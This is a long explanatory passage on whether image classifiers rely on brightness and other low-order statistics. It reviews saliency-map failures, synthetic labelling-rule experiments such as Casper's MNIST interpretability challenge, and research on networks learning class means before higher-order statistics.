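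Plain gradients were the same for both networks, but gradient × input differed because it multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, which depends on the format. The invented brightness detector, whose score is 130 − m, shows how much the format matters. Its gradient is −1/N at every pixel. The table multiplies the pixel scores by N to make them readable.

| Saliency map | Tank (40) | Trees (120) | Sky (200) |
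|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Gradient × input | −40 | −120 | −200 |
| Gradient × input, with 120 subtracted from every pixel first | +80 | 0 | −80 |

Subtracting a constant near the dataset's average is ordinary preprocessing, and the detector's outputs stay the same if its bias is adjusted to compensate. But its map now marks the tank as the only evidence for "tank".

Integrated gradients has the same weakness. It averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the real one and multiplies the result by the difference between the two images. For the brightness detector, a black reference gives the second row of the table and a grey reference of 120 gives the third. Kindermans and colleagues found that a black reference avoided the problem if it shifted along with the images. The black reference failed when they added a fixed picture, such as a chequerboard,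 to every image instead of a single constant. The chequerboard appeared in the map even though the first layer's biases cancelled it too and the network never responded to it.

### Would a heatmap expose a brightness detector?

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* predicts that a brightness detector's heatmap would not concentrate on the tank. This is true of a plain gradient map if the network uses only mean brightness. It can be wrong for grey occlusion, gradient × input and integrated gradients, which may all highlight the tank because it is darker than its surroundings. The paper also predicts that the detector's filters would look like noise, which is doubtful because an averaging filter has equal weights and would appear as a plain square.

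When a network combines brightness with shape, its dependence on brightness is harder to detect, because it would add roughly the same small amount to every pixel of the map. The reliance of Dietterich's insect classifier on bubbles was much easier to detect, because the bubbles were in particular places that a map could highlight.

Experiments with deliberately planted cues support this concern. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks that verifiably relied on a false cue, then tested whether explanations would reveal it to someone who did not know what to look for. The explanations they tested were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Saliency methods also indicated reliance on cues that the network did not use. A reply, *Explainer Divergence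 Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some explanations may work, and tests this by comparing explanations from networks that learned a false cue with those from networks that did not. Someone checking a single suspect network usually cannot make this comparison, because they have no version of it that did not learn the cue.

Benchmarks for saliency methods often leave out global cues by design. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) adds a watermark to X-ray images and reassigns labels so that a network must use the watermark to be accurate. A good saliency map should then highlight the watermark. The procedure requires the added cue to affect only part of the image, which excludes a change in overall brightness. A method could therefore do well on this benchmark and still fail to detect reliance on average brightness.

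Doubts about saliency methods persist. *Feature salience* (2026) describes an experiment with 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs. In one version, a translucent watermark appears on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so it helps to predict the label. In another, it appears on half of each and predicts nothing. In a third, it appears only in the test images. If saliency methods measured how useful a cue was for the task, they should give the watermark much more importance in the first version than in the others. The paper concludes, in its full title, that explanations follow "feature salience" and "not task-informativeness".

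Researchers still use the check with random weights on newer designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a vision transformer and reports that the maps changed greatly as the weights became random. The maps therefore depend on the weights, but a map can pass this check and still be unable to show a dependence on overall brightness.

The mammogram audit adds a control that involves no classifier. It makes a slightly blurred and a heavily blurred copy of each image, subtracts the heavily blurred copy from the other, and keeps the positive values, which mark small spots brighter than their surroundings. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* attributes a gap in a saliency method's results to more than the images themselves only if it is larger than the gap for this simple map. To check a heatmap for brightness effects, one could compare it with a blurred copy of the photograph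 and with the negative of that copy. If it closely matches either, the heatmap may only be tracking brightness, for example by highlighting the tank because it is the darkest part of the picture.

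## What do probes find when the true labelling rule is known?

Nobody can check whether a brightness test is right about an ordinary trained network, because nobody knows what the network uses. Some researchers have therefore written the labelling rule themselves, so they know exactly how brightness affects the correct label. The network may still arrive at that label in a different way.

### A disc whose grey level decides the class

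Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy divided the grey scale into bands 30 levels wide and assigned each band to one of three classes. Discs with a grey level of 0 to 30, 120 to 150 or 210 to 240 belong to class 0, discs between 30 and 60 to class 1, and discs between 180 and 210 to class 2. They made the rule non-monotonic, so the class doesn't simply go up or down as the disc gets brighter, because telling dark discs from light ones would have been too easy.

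Each image starts out black. A program draws a disc with a radius of 16 to 42 pixels, covering 5 to 34 per cent of the image, and then scatters 50 to 70 small squares over the image.

Mean intensity is a poor predictor of the disc's grey level because it also depends on the disc's radius. A disc of level 225 and radius 16 has the same total intensity as a disc of level 36 and radius 40, since 225 × 16² = 36 × 40². Both raise the image's mean by about 11 levels, but the first belongs to class 0 and the second to class 1. Enlarging the first disc to a radius of 42 would raise its contribution from 11 levels to 76 without changing its class.

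A network that measured only the disc's grey level would seem to depend on the mean in two of the earlier tests. Adding 30 to every pixel raises a disc's grey level from 15 to 45, which changes its class from 0 to 1. Giving all images the same mean also changes the disc's grey level, by an amount that depends on the disc's size. A better test for these images is to change the disc's radius and keep its grey level fixed, which changes the mean but not the correct label.

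### What the permuted images can show

Networks trained and tested on images with permuted pixels were less accurate than those trained on intact images, by about seven percentage points for the small design and less than one for the large. In their main text, Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy take the small network's drop as a sign that it "relies on shape cues as well as image intensity cues". But their appendix describes classifying the permuted images as a separate, harder task, so the drop does not show whether the network trained on intact images used shape.

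Unsurprisingly, the label survives the permutation, since even the smallest disc has about 800 pixels of one value, while a noise square has at most 81. A network can detect pixels in each class's bands and sum the detections. It can do this before any pooling, whereas a non-monotonic rule about the mean would need a nonlinear layer after pooling.

The small network's design may explain why it did worse. Its first layer has only two filters, which move four pixels at a time and so miss seven of every 16 pixels. Inside an intact disc, the missed pixels hardly matter, because all nine pixels under a filter usually have the same value. In a permuted image, the nine pixels are an arbitrary mixture, most of them black.

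### Looking inside the disc network

Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy drew "intensity activation plots" to see what the channels had learned. For each grey level, they took many images with discs of that level and averaged a channel's post-ReLU activation over all positions. In an intermediate layer of the small network, each channel responded to a particular range of grey levels that matched part of the labelling rule.

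The program chose the disc's grey level independently of its size, its position and the noise, so differences in the average activation are effects of the grey level. With ordinary photographs, a plot like this would show only a correlation. Mean intensity is an unlikely explanation for the match, because discs of level 135 raise the mean by 7 to 46 levels, depending on their size. A channel tuned to the mean would therefore respond to a wide, blurred range of grey levels.

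The plots do not show whether later layers use these channels. One could test this by replacing a channel's activations with those from an image that has a different disc, but Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy did not report such an experiment.

They also made saliency maps. They began with Guided Backpropagation, but it tends to mark edges whether or not the edges matter, and here they wanted to know about the disc's interior. So they measured the influence of whole patches. They first applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the patterns along which data vary most, to patches from the training images. For each pattern p, placed somewhere in the image I, they calculated how fast the output f changes when a little of p is added:

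∂f(I + αp)/∂α = p₁·∂f/∂x₁ + … + p_N·∂f/∂x_N, at α = 0.

If p is flat, this is the sum of the gradient over one patch, so it is a local version of the uniform-shift test. As in Guided Backpropagation, the method left out paths through the network that contained negative steps. It then kept the largest result over all patterns and several patch sizes.

In the successful examples, the maps mark the inside of the disc, which is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy found this on "many test images" but gave no count. They kept the largest result over all patterns, so a pixel could be marked because of a striped pattern instead of a flat one. A map for the flat pattern alone would have tested brightness more directly. They also did not report repeating the maps with random weights, a check that Guided Backpropagation fails.

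### Networks trained to output the mean

The correct answer can also be the statistic itself. Biesheuvel, Viering and colleagues tested this case in *Are CNNs that Learn to Predict Image Statistics Invariant to Domain Shifts?*, a student project at Delft University of Technology. They trained networks to output the mean, median, standard deviation or variance of an image's pixels. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in white on black, each 28 by 28 pixels. The networks had two convolutional layers, each followed by max-pooling, and two fully connected layers.

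The "domain shift" in the title is a systematic difference between training and test images. Biesheuvel and colleagues created it by rotating digits, inverting them into negatives, or replacing them with noise. They trained each network ten times from different random starts and compared its average error with the error from always guessing the median correct answer. For the negatives, they took this median from the training images.

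| Training images | Test images | Mean: network's error | Mean: constant guess | Standard deviation: network's error | Standard deviation: constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | Rotated by 45° | 3.6 | 8.8 | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| Upright | Rotated by 180° | 2.8 | 8.8 | 3.8 | 9.7 |
| Randomly rotated | Upright | 2.9 | 8.8 | 5.0 | 9.7 |
| Upright | Negatives | 157.3 | 189.2 | 37.4 | 9.7 |
| Randomly rotated | Noise | 10.2 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 9.8 |

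A convolutional network can in principle compute the mean exactly, but these networks only approximated it. Max-pooling makes an exact average harder to compute because it keeps only one of every four values. Four of the ten networks trained on upright digits to output the mean reached the limit of 40 passes through the training data, so longer training might have improved them.

The networks' answers also depended on how the pixels were arranged, even though the mean does not. The networks were less accurate on digits tilted by 45 degrees than on upside-down ones, although tilting a digit hardly changes its mean. One network's average error was 4.7 levels on tilted digits and 2.3 on upside-down ones.

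The trained networks differ most clearly from a true average on the negatives. Inverting a digit raises a typical mean from about 33 to about 222, and a network that averaged the pixels would output the new mean exactly. The trained networks had an error of 157, so if they always guessed too low, their outputs rose only to about 65. They still beat the constant guess, but that guess was about 33 and so was off by 189 levels.

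The result for standard deviation is stranger. Inverting an image doesn't change its standard deviation, so the correct answers stayed the same, but the networks' average error on inverted images was almost four times that of the constant guess. Biesheuvel and colleagues could only speculate about the cause.

The networks may have estimated the standard deviation from brightness. If a fraction q of an image's pixels is white and the rest are black, the mean is 255q and the standard deviation is 255√(q(1 − q)). At q = 0.1 these are 25.5 and 76.5, and at q = 0.2 they are 51 and 102. Both increase together, so brightness is a good basis for estimating the standard deviation of white digits on black. In a negative with q = 0.9, the standard deviation is again 76.5 but the mean is 229.5, so an estimate based on brightness would be badly wrong. Testing the networks on images with equal standard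 deviations and different means would show whether this explanation is right.

*How does imbalanced data affect performance of regression CNNs?* reports that networks trained on synthetic images learned standard deviation reasonably well even when some values were missing from the training set, so the failure does not mean that networks can't learn it.

For the median, the constant guess had an average error of 0.0 in every test except the one on negatives, and the networks did not beat it. Biesheuvel and colleagues wrote that the reason was unclear to them. The reason is probably that more than half of the pixels in nearly every digit are black, so the median is nearly always 0. No network can improve on a guess that is already right, so the experiment can't show whether networks can learn medians.

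The ten networks had the same design and training procedure, but their errors for standard deviation on noise ranged from 3.4 to 26.7. Six beat the constant guess. Biesheuvel and colleagues concluded that edges and shapes seem to matter little for these tasks. That may be true of the six, but the other four evidently computed something that worked only on digits. A brightness test may therefore give different results on two networks with the same design and training procedure.

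### A secret rule for handwritten digits

Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy knew what to look for in their network. Stephen Casper, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set a harder test in February 2023. He used a secret rule to label each MNIST digit as 0 or 1, trained a small network on these labels, and challenged others to recover the rule from the network. The network's labels matched the rule's on 95.58 per cent of test images. Casper said that the rule was simple and gave a picture of a handwritten 1 as a hint.

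The challenge was aimed at mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what calculation a trained network carries out. Casper explains in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that researchers in this field often choose the networks and tasks they explain, so their successes may come from convenient choices. In the challenge, someone else made those choices.

Casper has since published the rule. It uses the L1 distance between an image and the hint, which is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding pixels. Images at a small or large distance have the label 1, and those at a medium distance have the label 0.

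*Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (StefanHex, 2023) describes how Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the challenge. The network has two convolutional layers with pooling, followed by a layer of 200 neurons and two output logits. Only the difference between the logits affects the answer, so Heimersheim and Hobbhahn began with the 200 neurons that feed into that difference.

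The first two principal components of these neurons' activations accounted for roughly 90 per cent of the variance. Plotted on these two components, the images formed a V, with those the network labelled 0 near the corner and those it labelled 1 along the two arms.

Next they made feature visualisations, artificial images optimised to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. Most looked like a handwritten 1 or its negative. The neurons that responded to a 1 pointed along one arm of the V, and those that responded to the negative pointed along the other. When they added the hint to the plot, it landed further along the first arm than any other image. The hint's negative matched the direction of the second arm.

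After some trial and error, they settled on a score for the similarity between an image x and the hint a:

s = x₁(a₁ − ½) + x₂(a₂ − ½) + … + x_N(a_N − ½).

The rule assigns label 0 if s lies between −17,305 and −7,762, and label 1 otherwise. Of the 60,000 images, about 17,000 have label 1 because they resemble the hint, and about 14,000 because they resemble its negative. The other 29,000 or so have label 0. (The summary at the top of the post mistakenly puts both extremes in class 0.) The rule agreed with the network on 96.2 per cent of images.

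Casper is confident that they would have succeeded without the hint, but this is hard to judge because they used it to identify both arms of the V.

### Why setting neurons to zero misled them

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn sorted the 200 neurons into 48 that detect a 1, 31 that detect its negative, and 121 that do nothing useful. To test this, they first ablated the detectors by setting them to zero, a common choice, and the network then assigned almost every image to class 1.

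This happened because the detectors for the negative have activations below zero when they detect nothing. In an invented example, h₁ is the activation of a detector for the 1 and h₂ that of a detector for the negative. The network answers "1" if h₁ + h₂ + 1 is positive. When neither detector detects anything, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is −3, so the total is −2 and the answer is "0". Setting h₂ to zero raises the total to 1 and changes the answer to "1", just as a weak detection would. Setting h₂ to −3, its lowest value, correctly turns the detector off.

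(The list of layers in the post includes a ReLU after the 200 neurons, which is hard to reconcile with activations below zero. One of the two details is probably wrong.)

When they instead set each neuron to its lowest value over the dataset, the results fitted their explanation. On images closer to the negative, silencing the 31 detectors reduced the network's performance to 50 per cent, while silencing the 48 had barely any effect. On images closer to the 1, it was the other way round. A score of 50 per cent is expected if no detectors work, because the network would then output "0" every time and roughly half of the images on each side have the label 0.

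Researchers are still studying how to choose the replacement value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes another method and reports that it measures a component's importance better than earlier methods.

Finally, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used causal scrubbing. According to Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, an explanation of a network implies that certain activations can be exchanged between inputs without changing the network's behaviour. The method makes all these exchanges and measures how much of the behaviour survives. For the digit network, the exchanges were:

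- A useless neuron received its activation from any random image.
- A detector that should be silent received its activation from another image on which it should be silent.
- A detector that should be active received its activation from an image with a similar score s.

When all the exchanges were made at once, the network kept 93 to 94 per cent of its original labels, provided the scores of the exchanged images differed by no more than about 1 per cent. Random exchanges would preserve about half of the labels, because the classes are nearly equal in size. The score s therefore captures most of the information that the last layer takes from these neurons. The test did not cover the convolutional layers, so it did not show how the network computes the score.

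### A network need not learn the rule behind its labels

Casper called this result a clear win for mechanistic interpretability, but his second challenge ended differently. He trained a transformer on pairs of whole numbers, labelled by a short program that combined powers, remainders and several thresholds. It was about 97 per cent accurate on new pairs. In another post, *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, the same two researchers explained how the network worked, but argued that it had not learned the program and that nobody could feasibly recover the program from it. Casper thinks the network labelled each pair by interpolating from nearby pairs. High accuracy on labels from a known rule therefore doesn't prove that the network contains the rule, as the Delft networks for standard deviation also suggest.

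The digit network may have been unusually easy to explain. An article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes a failed attempt to understand ordinary MNIST classifiers. Networks without a hidden layer were fairly simple, because each pixel supports or opposes each digit. When the researchers added a hidden layer, they found that its neurons "appear inscrutable". Casper's network also had a hidden layer, but its labels came from comparing images with a single picture, which gave the neurons an unusually simple task.

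Casper called both challenges toy problems and announced a larger competition. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, that competition ended in March 2024 with four successful entries. Contestants had to rediscover trojans, which are hidden triggers that the organisers had planted to make a network give a chosen answer. Small networks are still popular for practice. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offers new ones monthly, trained on tasks such as counting the distinct symbols in a list.

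### Why their answer matches the true rule

Casper's rule uses a distance, while Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's uses a sum of products. For black-and-white images, the two are equivalent. If x and a are each either 0 or 1, then

|x − a| = x + a − 2xa.

For example, two white pixels give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and a white and a black pixel give 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Adding up all the pixels gives

distance = sum(x) + sum(a) − 2·sum(xa) = sum(a) − 2·sum(x(a − ½)).

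The last sum is the score s. Because sum(a) is the same for every image, the distance falls by 2 whenever the score rises by 1. Images at a medium distance therefore have a medium score, and both rules label the same images 0.

MNIST digits also have grey pixels along the edges of their strokes, where the formula can exceed the true difference by 2·min(x, a)·(1 − max(x, a)). This error is zero unless both pixels are grey, and it is at most ½. It may explain some of the 3.8 per cent of images on which the recovered rule and the network disagree. Most of these disagreements could be the network's mistakes, since it disagreed with Casper's labels on 4.4 per cent of test images.

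The distance in the labelling rule depends on both the total brightness of the image (sum(x)) and the brightness of the pixels that are also white in the hint (sum(xa)).

The thresholds on s translate into limits on an image's mean intensity. The digits must run from 0 to 255 and the hint from 0 to 1, because if both ran from 0 to 1, s would stay between −392 and 392, too narrow a range for these thresholds. For an image with no white or grey pixels in common with the hint, s is minus half the total brightness. The label is then 0 if the total is between 15,524 and 34,610, which is a mean intensity between 19.8 and 44.1. Each white pixel that the image shares with the hint raises both limits on the mean by 255/392, or 0.65 levels.

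| White pixels shared with the hint | Label 1: near the hint | Label 0 | Label 1: far from the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mean below 19.8 | 19.8 to 44.1 | Above 44.1 |
| 20 | Below 32.8 | 32.8 to 57.2 | Above 57.2 |
| 40 | Below 45.8 | 45.8 to 70.2 | Above 70.2 |

A nearly black image counts as close to the hint even if they share no white pixels, because most of the hint is black too. A bright digit whose strokes don't overlap the hint's is far from it. This probably explains why the digit furthest along the second arm of the V was a 0, which Heimersheim and Hobbhahn noticed but could not use. A 0 has a lot of white but usually an empty middle, where a 1 has its stroke.

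### What a brightness test would have found

A test of mean intensity would have found a real effect in this network. The recovered rule assigns the label 1 to every image with a mean intensity below 19.8, whatever the image shows, so brightness predicts some of the labels perfectly.

A uniform shift would also change many answers. Suppose the hint has 80 white pixels. Adding c to every pixel of a digit then changes s by 80c − 392c, or −312c, if the software allows values above 255. An image with a score of −7,000 has label 1. Brightening it by 10 levels lowers the score to −10,120 and changes the label to 0. Brightening it by 40 levels lowers the score to −19,480, and the label is 1 again.

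No test of the mean can reveal that the label also depends on how many white pixels a digit shares with the hint. For example, a digit with a mean of 40 has the label 0 if it shares 20 white pixels and 1 if it shares 40. Someone who ran only these tests could reasonably conclude that the network checks whether a digit has medium brightness, which would be correct for digits that share no white pixels with the hint.

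Rearranging the white pixels would reveal it. Moving one white pixel from outside the hint's stroke to inside it keeps the mean the same and raises the score by 255. Thirty-eight such moves are enough to span the whole range of scores for class 0.

Changing single pixels would also work. Brightening a pixel by 10 levels raises the score by 5 if the pixel is white in the hint and lowers it by 5 if it is black, so a map of these effects is a picture of the 1. However, the effect on the network's answer depends on which end of the class 0 range an image is near. A higher score favours the label 1 for images close to the hint, but the label 0 for images far from it. These effects could almost cancel out in a map averaged over all images, so it would be better to average the two groups separately.

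None of these tests requires access to the network's neurons. Casper reports that one person found the labelling rule from the hint just by playing with the model.

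## Do networks trained on natural images use class means and other low-order statistics?

Nobody has written down a rule for telling photographs of cats from photographs of ships, so we can't compare a network's behaviour with the true rule, as we can in Casper's challenge. Researchers can instead measure simple statistics of each class and make images in which only those statistics indicate the class. Their experiments suggest that networks rely on these statistics early in training and much less by the end.

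Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, proposed that this order is general. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the weights after each small batch of images. They hypothesized that a network first separates classes by their average values at each pixel position, then also uses the covariances between positions, and only later uses higher-order statistics, which describe how three or more positions vary together. They call this the distributional simplicity bias.

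### Why training might start with the means

Refinetti and colleagues derived the order for a perceptron with one neuron, whose output depends on a weighted sum of the pixels. With two classes, training first turns the weights towards the difference between the class mean images:

w ∝ μ₁ − μ₂.

The weights then turn towards a rule called Fisher's linear discriminant,

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂),

where Σ is the matrix of covariances within the classes. Fourth-order statistics improve the rule further.

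Suppose images have two pixels, and class 1 is on average 20 levels brighter than class 2 in the left pixel and 10 levels brighter in the right. Within each class, each pixel has a variance of 100, and the two have a covariance of 80 because lighting affects both. The weights first approach a ratio of 2 to 1 and later 2 to −1. If the pixel values follow normal distributions, accuracy rises from 81 to 87 per cent, because the later rule uses the right pixel to correct for lighting. The sum of the weights falls from 3 to 1, so a uniform shift in brightness has a third of its earlier effect.

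For images of any size, the weights of the early rule add up to N times the difference in average brightness between the classes. A perceptron at this stage therefore responds to brightness whenever one class is brighter on average. Refinetti and colleagues note that their derivation does not readily extend even to two-layer networks, so the evidence for larger networks has to come from experiments.

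Belrose and colleagues give a less formal argument that covers larger networks. For a single pixel with mean μ, they expand the average loss as

average L = L(μ) + L″(μ)·(variance)/2 + L‴(μ)·(third central moment)/6 + …

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the higher-order terms tend to be tiny before training, because the moments shrink and the divisors grow with order. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the low-order terms will matter first during training.

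### Training on simplified copies of CIFAR-10

Refinetti and colleagues tested the hypothesis by making copies of CIFAR-10 that preserved its statistics to different degrees. They trained a ResNet-18 on each copy, starting from the same weights, and tested it on real photographs. The table shows how long during training each network remained as accurate as one trained on the real photographs.

| Training images | What they preserve | Matched the real training for |
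|---|---|---|
| Random draws from one Gaussian distribution per class | Class means and covariances | About 50 steps |
| Images from generative adversarial networks | Means, covariances and some higher-order statistics | About 1,000 steps |
| Images from a diffusion model | Higher-order statistics more accurately | About 2,000 steps |

Each step used 128 images, so the Gaussian copy was an adequate substitute for only about the first 6,400 images. Four other designs, including a vision transformer, showed the same order, as did a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The results on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, were less clear. Small networks at first did equally well with the Gaussian copy, but deeper ones fell behind very early in training.

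Equal accuracy is also indirect evidence, because two networks can both label 30 per cent of the test photographs correctly but get different ones right or use different cues. Belrose and colleagues therefore reversed the design, training networks on real photographs and testing them on artificial ones.

### Giving cats the statistics of ships

Belrose and colleagues use two criteria for whether a network depends on low-order statistics:

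- If cats receive the low-order statistics of ships, the network should classify them as ships.
- If images lose their higher-order information, the network should remain accurate.

The first criterion is a version of the swap test that uses the statistics of a whole class. Suppose three cat photographs have the values 45, 80 and 115 at one pixel position, and three ship photographs have 70, 90 and 200. The mean is 80 for the cats and 120 for the ships, and the standard deviation for the ships is twice that for the cats. Belrose and colleagues edit the cat photographs in three ways.

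| Edit | 45 becomes | 80 becomes | 115 becomes | What now matches the ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | 85 | 120 | 155 | Mean |
| Gaussian optimal transport | 50 | 120 | 190 | Mean and variance |
| Quantile normalisation | 70 | 90 | 200 | All the values |

Quantile normalisation replaces each value with the ship value of the same rank, so the darkest cat value becomes the darkest ship value. If F(x) is the share of a class's values that are no greater than x, the edit is

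x → F_ship⁻¹(F_cat(x)).

Belrose and colleagues apply it separately at every position and in every colour channel, which leaves the relations between positions largely intact. A photograph of a Pekinese dog edited to match goldfish still clearly showed a dog, with slightly darker grass and reddish fur. They treat the edit as first-order, though it also changes the variance at each position.

Gaussian optimal transport changes the covariances between positions too. It maps an image x from class P to

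T(x) = A(x − μ_P) + μ_Q, with A = Σ_P^(−1/2) (Σ_P^(1/2) Σ_Q Σ_P^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_P^(−1/2),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of each class. At a single position, A is the ratio of the standard deviations, so T(x) = 2(x − 80) + 120 in the example. With many positions, A also mixes pixels together until their covariances match those of the target class. Of all edits that achieve this, it moves the images the least, measured by average squared distance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so each covariance matrix has about 9.4 million entries. Memory use grows with the fourth power of the image's width, and Belrose and colleagues therefore used images no larger than 64 by 64.

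### Removing everything except the simple statistics

For the second criterion, Belrose and colleagues used random images that, like the fake digits described earlier, keep only a class's low-order statistics. These images have the maximum entropy, or randomness, possible given those statistics.

If we fix the mean and variance at one position and put no limits on the values, the most random distribution is a normal distribution. For the ships in the example, it has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 57. Some of its values fall below 0 or above 255, so Belrose and colleagues also used an optimisation method to generate images whose values stay between 0 and 255.

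If we fix only the mean and keep the values in range, the most random distribution rises or falls exponentially from black to white. With a mean of 64, for example, black is about 36 times as likely as white. With a mean of 127.5, every value is equally likely.

Belrose and colleagues' main first-order method is simpler and picks a value for each position independently, from the values that the class has there. A new "ship" therefore has 70, 90 or 200 at the example position with equal probability. This preserves how often each value occurs at each position but destroys the relations between positions.

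### The effect appears early and then fades

Belrose and colleagues trained two modern designs, the convolutional ConvNeXt V2 and the transformer Swin V2, for 65,536 steps. Between about step 16 and step 4,096, both designs tended to classify quantile-normalised CIFAR-10 images as the target class. The effect peaked at about step 512. With second-order edits, ConvNeXt chose the target class for more than 40 per cent of the images at step 1,024, compared with 10 per cent by chance.

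The maximum-entropy images gave a similar result. Accuracy peaked earlier and at a lower level on the first-order images than on the second-order ones. On some datasets, networks early in training were more accurate on images of independent random pixels than on real photographs. By the end of training, accuracy on the artificial images had fallen, often to below 10 per cent. Network size made little difference.

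These step counts are not comparable with those of Refinetti and colleagues. Belrose and colleagues gradually increased the size of the training steps over the first 2,000, so at the peak, at step 512, the steps were about a quarter of their full size. To check that the result did not depend on this choice, they also trained a third design with a different method and no gradual increase.

The pattern also varied between datasets. Accuracy fell only modestly on MNIST, probably because means and covariances are enough to produce realistic digits. On photographs of house numbers, no network ever did better than chance on first-order images. Belrose and colleagues suggest that this is because the colours, fonts and backgrounds vary too much. For example, if some digits are light on dark and others dark on light, averaging the images nearly cancels the digits out.

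A trained network may still use class means even if the result on the edited photographs is below 10 per cent. The ship statistics might reduce the score for "cat" from 9 to 6 without changing the answer, because the network may still recognise the cat's shape. The experiment shows which evidence determines the answer when the two kinds conflict, and late in training this was usually the higher-order evidence. We would need to measure the change in the scores to find out how much influence the means still have.

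### How much of this is about brightness?

These edits transfer information about mean intensity, but they don't isolate it. A class's average mean intensity is the average pixel value of its mean image. The variance of mean intensity within the class is the sum of all entries in its covariance matrix, divided by N². Giving cats the means and covariances of ships therefore also gives them the ships' average brightness and spread in brightness.

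However, a CIFAR-10 class mean image contains 3,072 numbers, and the average intensities of the three colour channels capture only part of that information. The 40 per cent result could come from these averages, from a blue upper half, or from a dark patch in the middle. A useful control would change only the channel averages and compare the result with that of the full edit.

Unlike the swap test described earlier, the edits also do not give each photograph a chosen mean brightness. If two cat photographs differ by 60 levels in mean intensity, they still differ by 60 after a mean shift, unless some pixel values reach the end of the scale.

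Brightness and colour may still account for much of the effect on some datasets. If objects can appear anywhere in the frame, the class mean images are nearly flat, and shifting one class to the mean of another mostly changes the overall colour. The reddish Pekinese seems to be an example.

### Can networks learn without these statistics?

Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, removed the statistics from the training images instead. They used LEACE, the erasure method described earlier for activations, to give every class the same mean image, so the classes no longer differed in average brightness. They measured how difficult learning was by training on datasets of increasing size and calculating the area under the validation loss curve.

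Removing the class means consistently made learning harder and increased the final loss, although the edited images looked almost unchanged to a person. The effect was similar across network designs, widths and depths. Class means are therefore useful during training. As with any retraining test, the result does not show whether a network trained on ordinary images still needs them when training ends.

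Equalising the covariances as well made simple feedforward networks learn more slowly. ConvNeXt and Swin also did worse at first, but after about 16 passes through the data their loss dropped sharply and ended lower than with unedited images. Quirke and Belrose call this "backfiring".

They propose that this happens because each class receives its own edit, which leaves a trace. For example, if the edit for cats changes white from 255 to 240 and the edit for ships changes it to 230, a pixel at exactly 240 is evidence of a cat. The same could happen in a brightness experiment that shifts each class by a different amount before training, especially if many pixels were originally pure white or black.

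Later work has found the same order with other methods. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) describes images as sums of waves. A wave's amplitude is its strength, and its phase determines where its peaks lie. In images whose statistics are the same at every position, the amplitudes determine the covariances, while the phases carry higher-order information, including edges.

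Ricci and colleagues trained a two-layer network to distinguish small patches of cotton from patches of lace, then tested it on patches whose Fourier phases they had swapped between the classes. Early in training, it did about as well on these as on the originals, so it must have been using amplitudes. Later in training, it did worse on the swapped patches because it had also learned to use the phases. The amplitude at frequency zero is proportional to mean intensity, so the amplitudes include brightness, but this test does not separate its effect from that of the other amplitudes.

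They also found that amplitudes can affect how a network learns even when they don't help it tell the classes apart. In their model, if pixels are uncorrelated and only the phases distinguish the classes, a single neuron needs more than about N³ examples to learn anything useful. For a 16-by-16 greyscale patch, N³ is almost 17 million. Natural images have much stronger broad waves than fine ones, and this imbalance greatly speeds up learning from the phases, even when it is identical in both classes.

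*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports the same order in networks trained to remove noise from images. The networks began to use higher-order correlations only after about 1,000 steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents the order as an established finding.

The cause of the distributional bias is less certain. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more research on how networks change during training, suggests that networks may simply learn the most frequent patterns first. In natural data, or in the data people collect, those patterns may happen to be easy to describe with low-order statistics. The paper also distinguishes this bias, which concerns the statistics of the data, from spectral bias, the tendency to learn slowly varying functions first. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) studies how the role of simplicity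 bias differs between kinds of image task, but it uses a frequency-based measure, so its results are only indirect evidence about class means.

Networks sometimes keep relying on a simple feature. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks trained on artificial data with one simple feature and several complex ones. Randomising the simple feature reduced performance to chance, while randomising all the complex ones had no effect. The simple feature alone was enough to classify every example correctly, so further training had no errors to correct. In CIFAR-10, a network that uses only class means still makes many errors that further training can correct.

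### What averaged noise can reveal

Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, tested how accurately class mean images alone can classify images. They multiplied each test image by each class mean image, pixel by pixel, added up the products and chose the class with the largest total. This classified 28.69 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

Class means are therefore predictive, and 28.69 per cent may be an underestimate. Unless the images are centred first, a bright class mean image gives a large total for almost any photograph. Subtracting half the sum of each mean image's squared values from its total would correct for this. The largest total would then belong to the class whose mean image is closest to the photograph.

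Borji and Lin mainly wanted to find the templates that networks use. They adapted a method from research on human vision in which the experimenter shows a viewer many images of random noise, sorts the images by the viewer's answers, and averages each group. If a classifier has a large positive weight for "7" at one pixel, the noise images it labels "7" will tend to be brighter at that pixel, and so will their average.

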